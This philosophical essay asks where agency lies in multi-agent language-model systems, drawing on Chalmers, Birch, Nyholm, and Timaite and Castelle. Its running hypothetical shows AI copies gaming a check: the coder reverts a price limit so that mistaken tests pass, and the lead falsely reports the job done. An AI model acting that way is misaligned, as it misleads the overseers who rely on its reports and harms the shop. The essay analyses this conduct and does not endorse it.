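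Suppose the shop with the delivery-charge program raises its limit for free delivery from £50 to £60. On Friday evening the programmer asks a language-model system to update the program by Monday. The system starts four copies of the same model: one to lead, one to read the shop's documents, one to write the code and one to write the tests. The reader finds the new limit, and the lead passes it to the coder. But the tester has opened an old page and writes tests for £50. When the new code fails these tests, the coder changes the limit back to £50 so that the code passes, and the lead reports that the job is done. On Monday, a customer who spends £55 gets free delivery when she should have paid for it.

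The agent here, if there was one, might have been the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. But all four copies share the same weights, which don't change over the weekend. If the weights were the agent, one agent would have been coding for £60 and testing for £50, while also helping a stranger with a poem. The weights explain why the copies tend to work in similar ways, but not why only one of them started from the wrong figure. Butlin applies his account to particular running systems, which is slightly awkward because none of the four copies has itself been trained. Each would have to inherit its goals from the training that produced the weights, much as your heart inherits its function from your ancestors' hearts.

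The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, rather than to the weights or the hardware. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, which leaves open whether the belief is real. The same goes for quasi-desires. Chalmers thinks a quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to one conversation and its memory, which he calls a thread. He compares the situation to the television series *Severance*, whose characters have separate memories of work and home. A thread can move between machines, just as an online shopping basket can without losing its contents.

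By this count, four quasi-agents worked on the shop's program. This explains the mistake well, because the tester's thread contained £50, the reader's contained £60, and neither had access to the other's thread. The count is less clear if engineers duplicate a conversation halfway through and continue both versions, or if a copy that has run out of space leaves a summary for a fresh one. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and largely avoids the interesting question of what we are interacting with, which would require an account that includes experience. But to find out what changed the limit to £50, we need the mechanics.

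Another candidate is the character that the model presents. All four copies may present the same careful assistant, so a single character can appear in four threads. One thread can also contain two characters, as when a user asks for a conversation between a pirate and a customs officer. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, ask whether such characters have minds that continue over time. They describe the philosopher Jonathan Birch's view that characters have no mental states and exist only as projections in the user's mind. Birch bases this view on the way processing is distributed, since several models may contribute to one conversation. If he is right, no character changed the limit, but something else may have.

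None of these candidates can change a file without help. The limit changed because an ordinary program carried out a command that the coder had written, so the coder's thread, the model and its tools changed it together. This combination is also the closest the system comes to having a body, which Steward expects of an agent. But engineers decide where this body ends each time they connect or remove a tool, whereas on the self-maintenance view an individual has to draw its own boundary.

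The goal of having a working program by Monday seems to belong to the whole team. If the coder had crashed, the lead would have started another, and if the lead had run out of space, a new copy could have taken over from its notes. But a single agent should also try to resolve contradictions in what it believes. A person who believes that the limit is £50, and then reads that it is £60, will normally check. Researchers could find out how far the team does this by changing the reader's figure to £70 and seeing whether the tests change as well. If they do, there is some reason to treat the four copies as one agent for this job; otherwise, they are more like four separate agents.

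### Counting the user in

The programmer set the goal and could have stopped the work at any time, so perhaps she is part of the agent too. Nyholm (2017) defends a similar view of automated cars and military robots in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*. He grants that an automated car is a fairly sophisticated agent. It pursues a destination using information about its surroundings, follows traffic rules, and defers to people who can stop it or update its software. But it can't discuss its reasons or defend or change its conduct in response to criticism, so it isn't a responsible agent.

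Nyholm also denies that the car acts independently. A child who plays with her toys while her parents keep an eye on her is acting individually, because playing was her idea. If a parent tells her to rake the leaves and watches to see that she does it properly, Nyholm calls this collaborative agency, even if the child does most of the work. An automated car is like the child raking leaves, because the traveller chooses the destination, and designers and lawmakers choose the rules. Whoever does most of the work is not necessarily the one responsible. If an adult gets a child to help him rob a bank, we blame the adult, even if the child holds the gun.

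The child does rake the leaves, but it is less obvious that the car *collaborates* with its passenger, because it has none of the obligations that Gilbert thinks partners in a joint action have to each other. Someone could accept everything Nyholm says about supervision and responsibility and still conclude that the passenger is using a very capable instrument.

Nyholm's account fits the shop's program reasonably well, although the programmer was away from her desk all weekend. It fits the July attack badly, because the agents were not doing anything a supervisor wanted. Nyholm sets aside cases where people lose control of a machine and says these cases will need a different analysis.

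Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is a status people attribute to one another, and sometimes to things, when holding them to account, rather than something inside an individual. They examine six definitions from 1990s AI research, five of which treat agency purely as a property of an individual and leave out accountability. They also compare a person walking, a person driving and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car. Who has to answer for an accident differs in each case, and we can't find out who by examining the person or the car alone.

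They suspect that companies stand to gain from the usual talk of AI products as "agents", which makes it easier to blame the product when something goes wrong. To test whether people really treat AI systems as agents, they ask whether you would give one a gift and expect something in return.

That is a good test of a social relationship, but a cat would also do badly on it, even though cats act. If agency were only attribution, it would also be hard to explain how an attribution could be mistaken. Timaite and Castelle accept something close to this view of agency when they write that language models are agents, but only for the researchers who describe them as deceiving and scheming. By the same reasoning, the shapes in Heider and Simmel's film were agents for the people who watched them.

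Their argument is more convincing about responsibility. The shop will want to know who should pay for Monday's free deliveries. It could reasonably ask the programmer, who didn't check the work, or the company that sold her the system to pay, and it doesn't have to decide first whether the tester, the coder or the whole team of copies was the agent.
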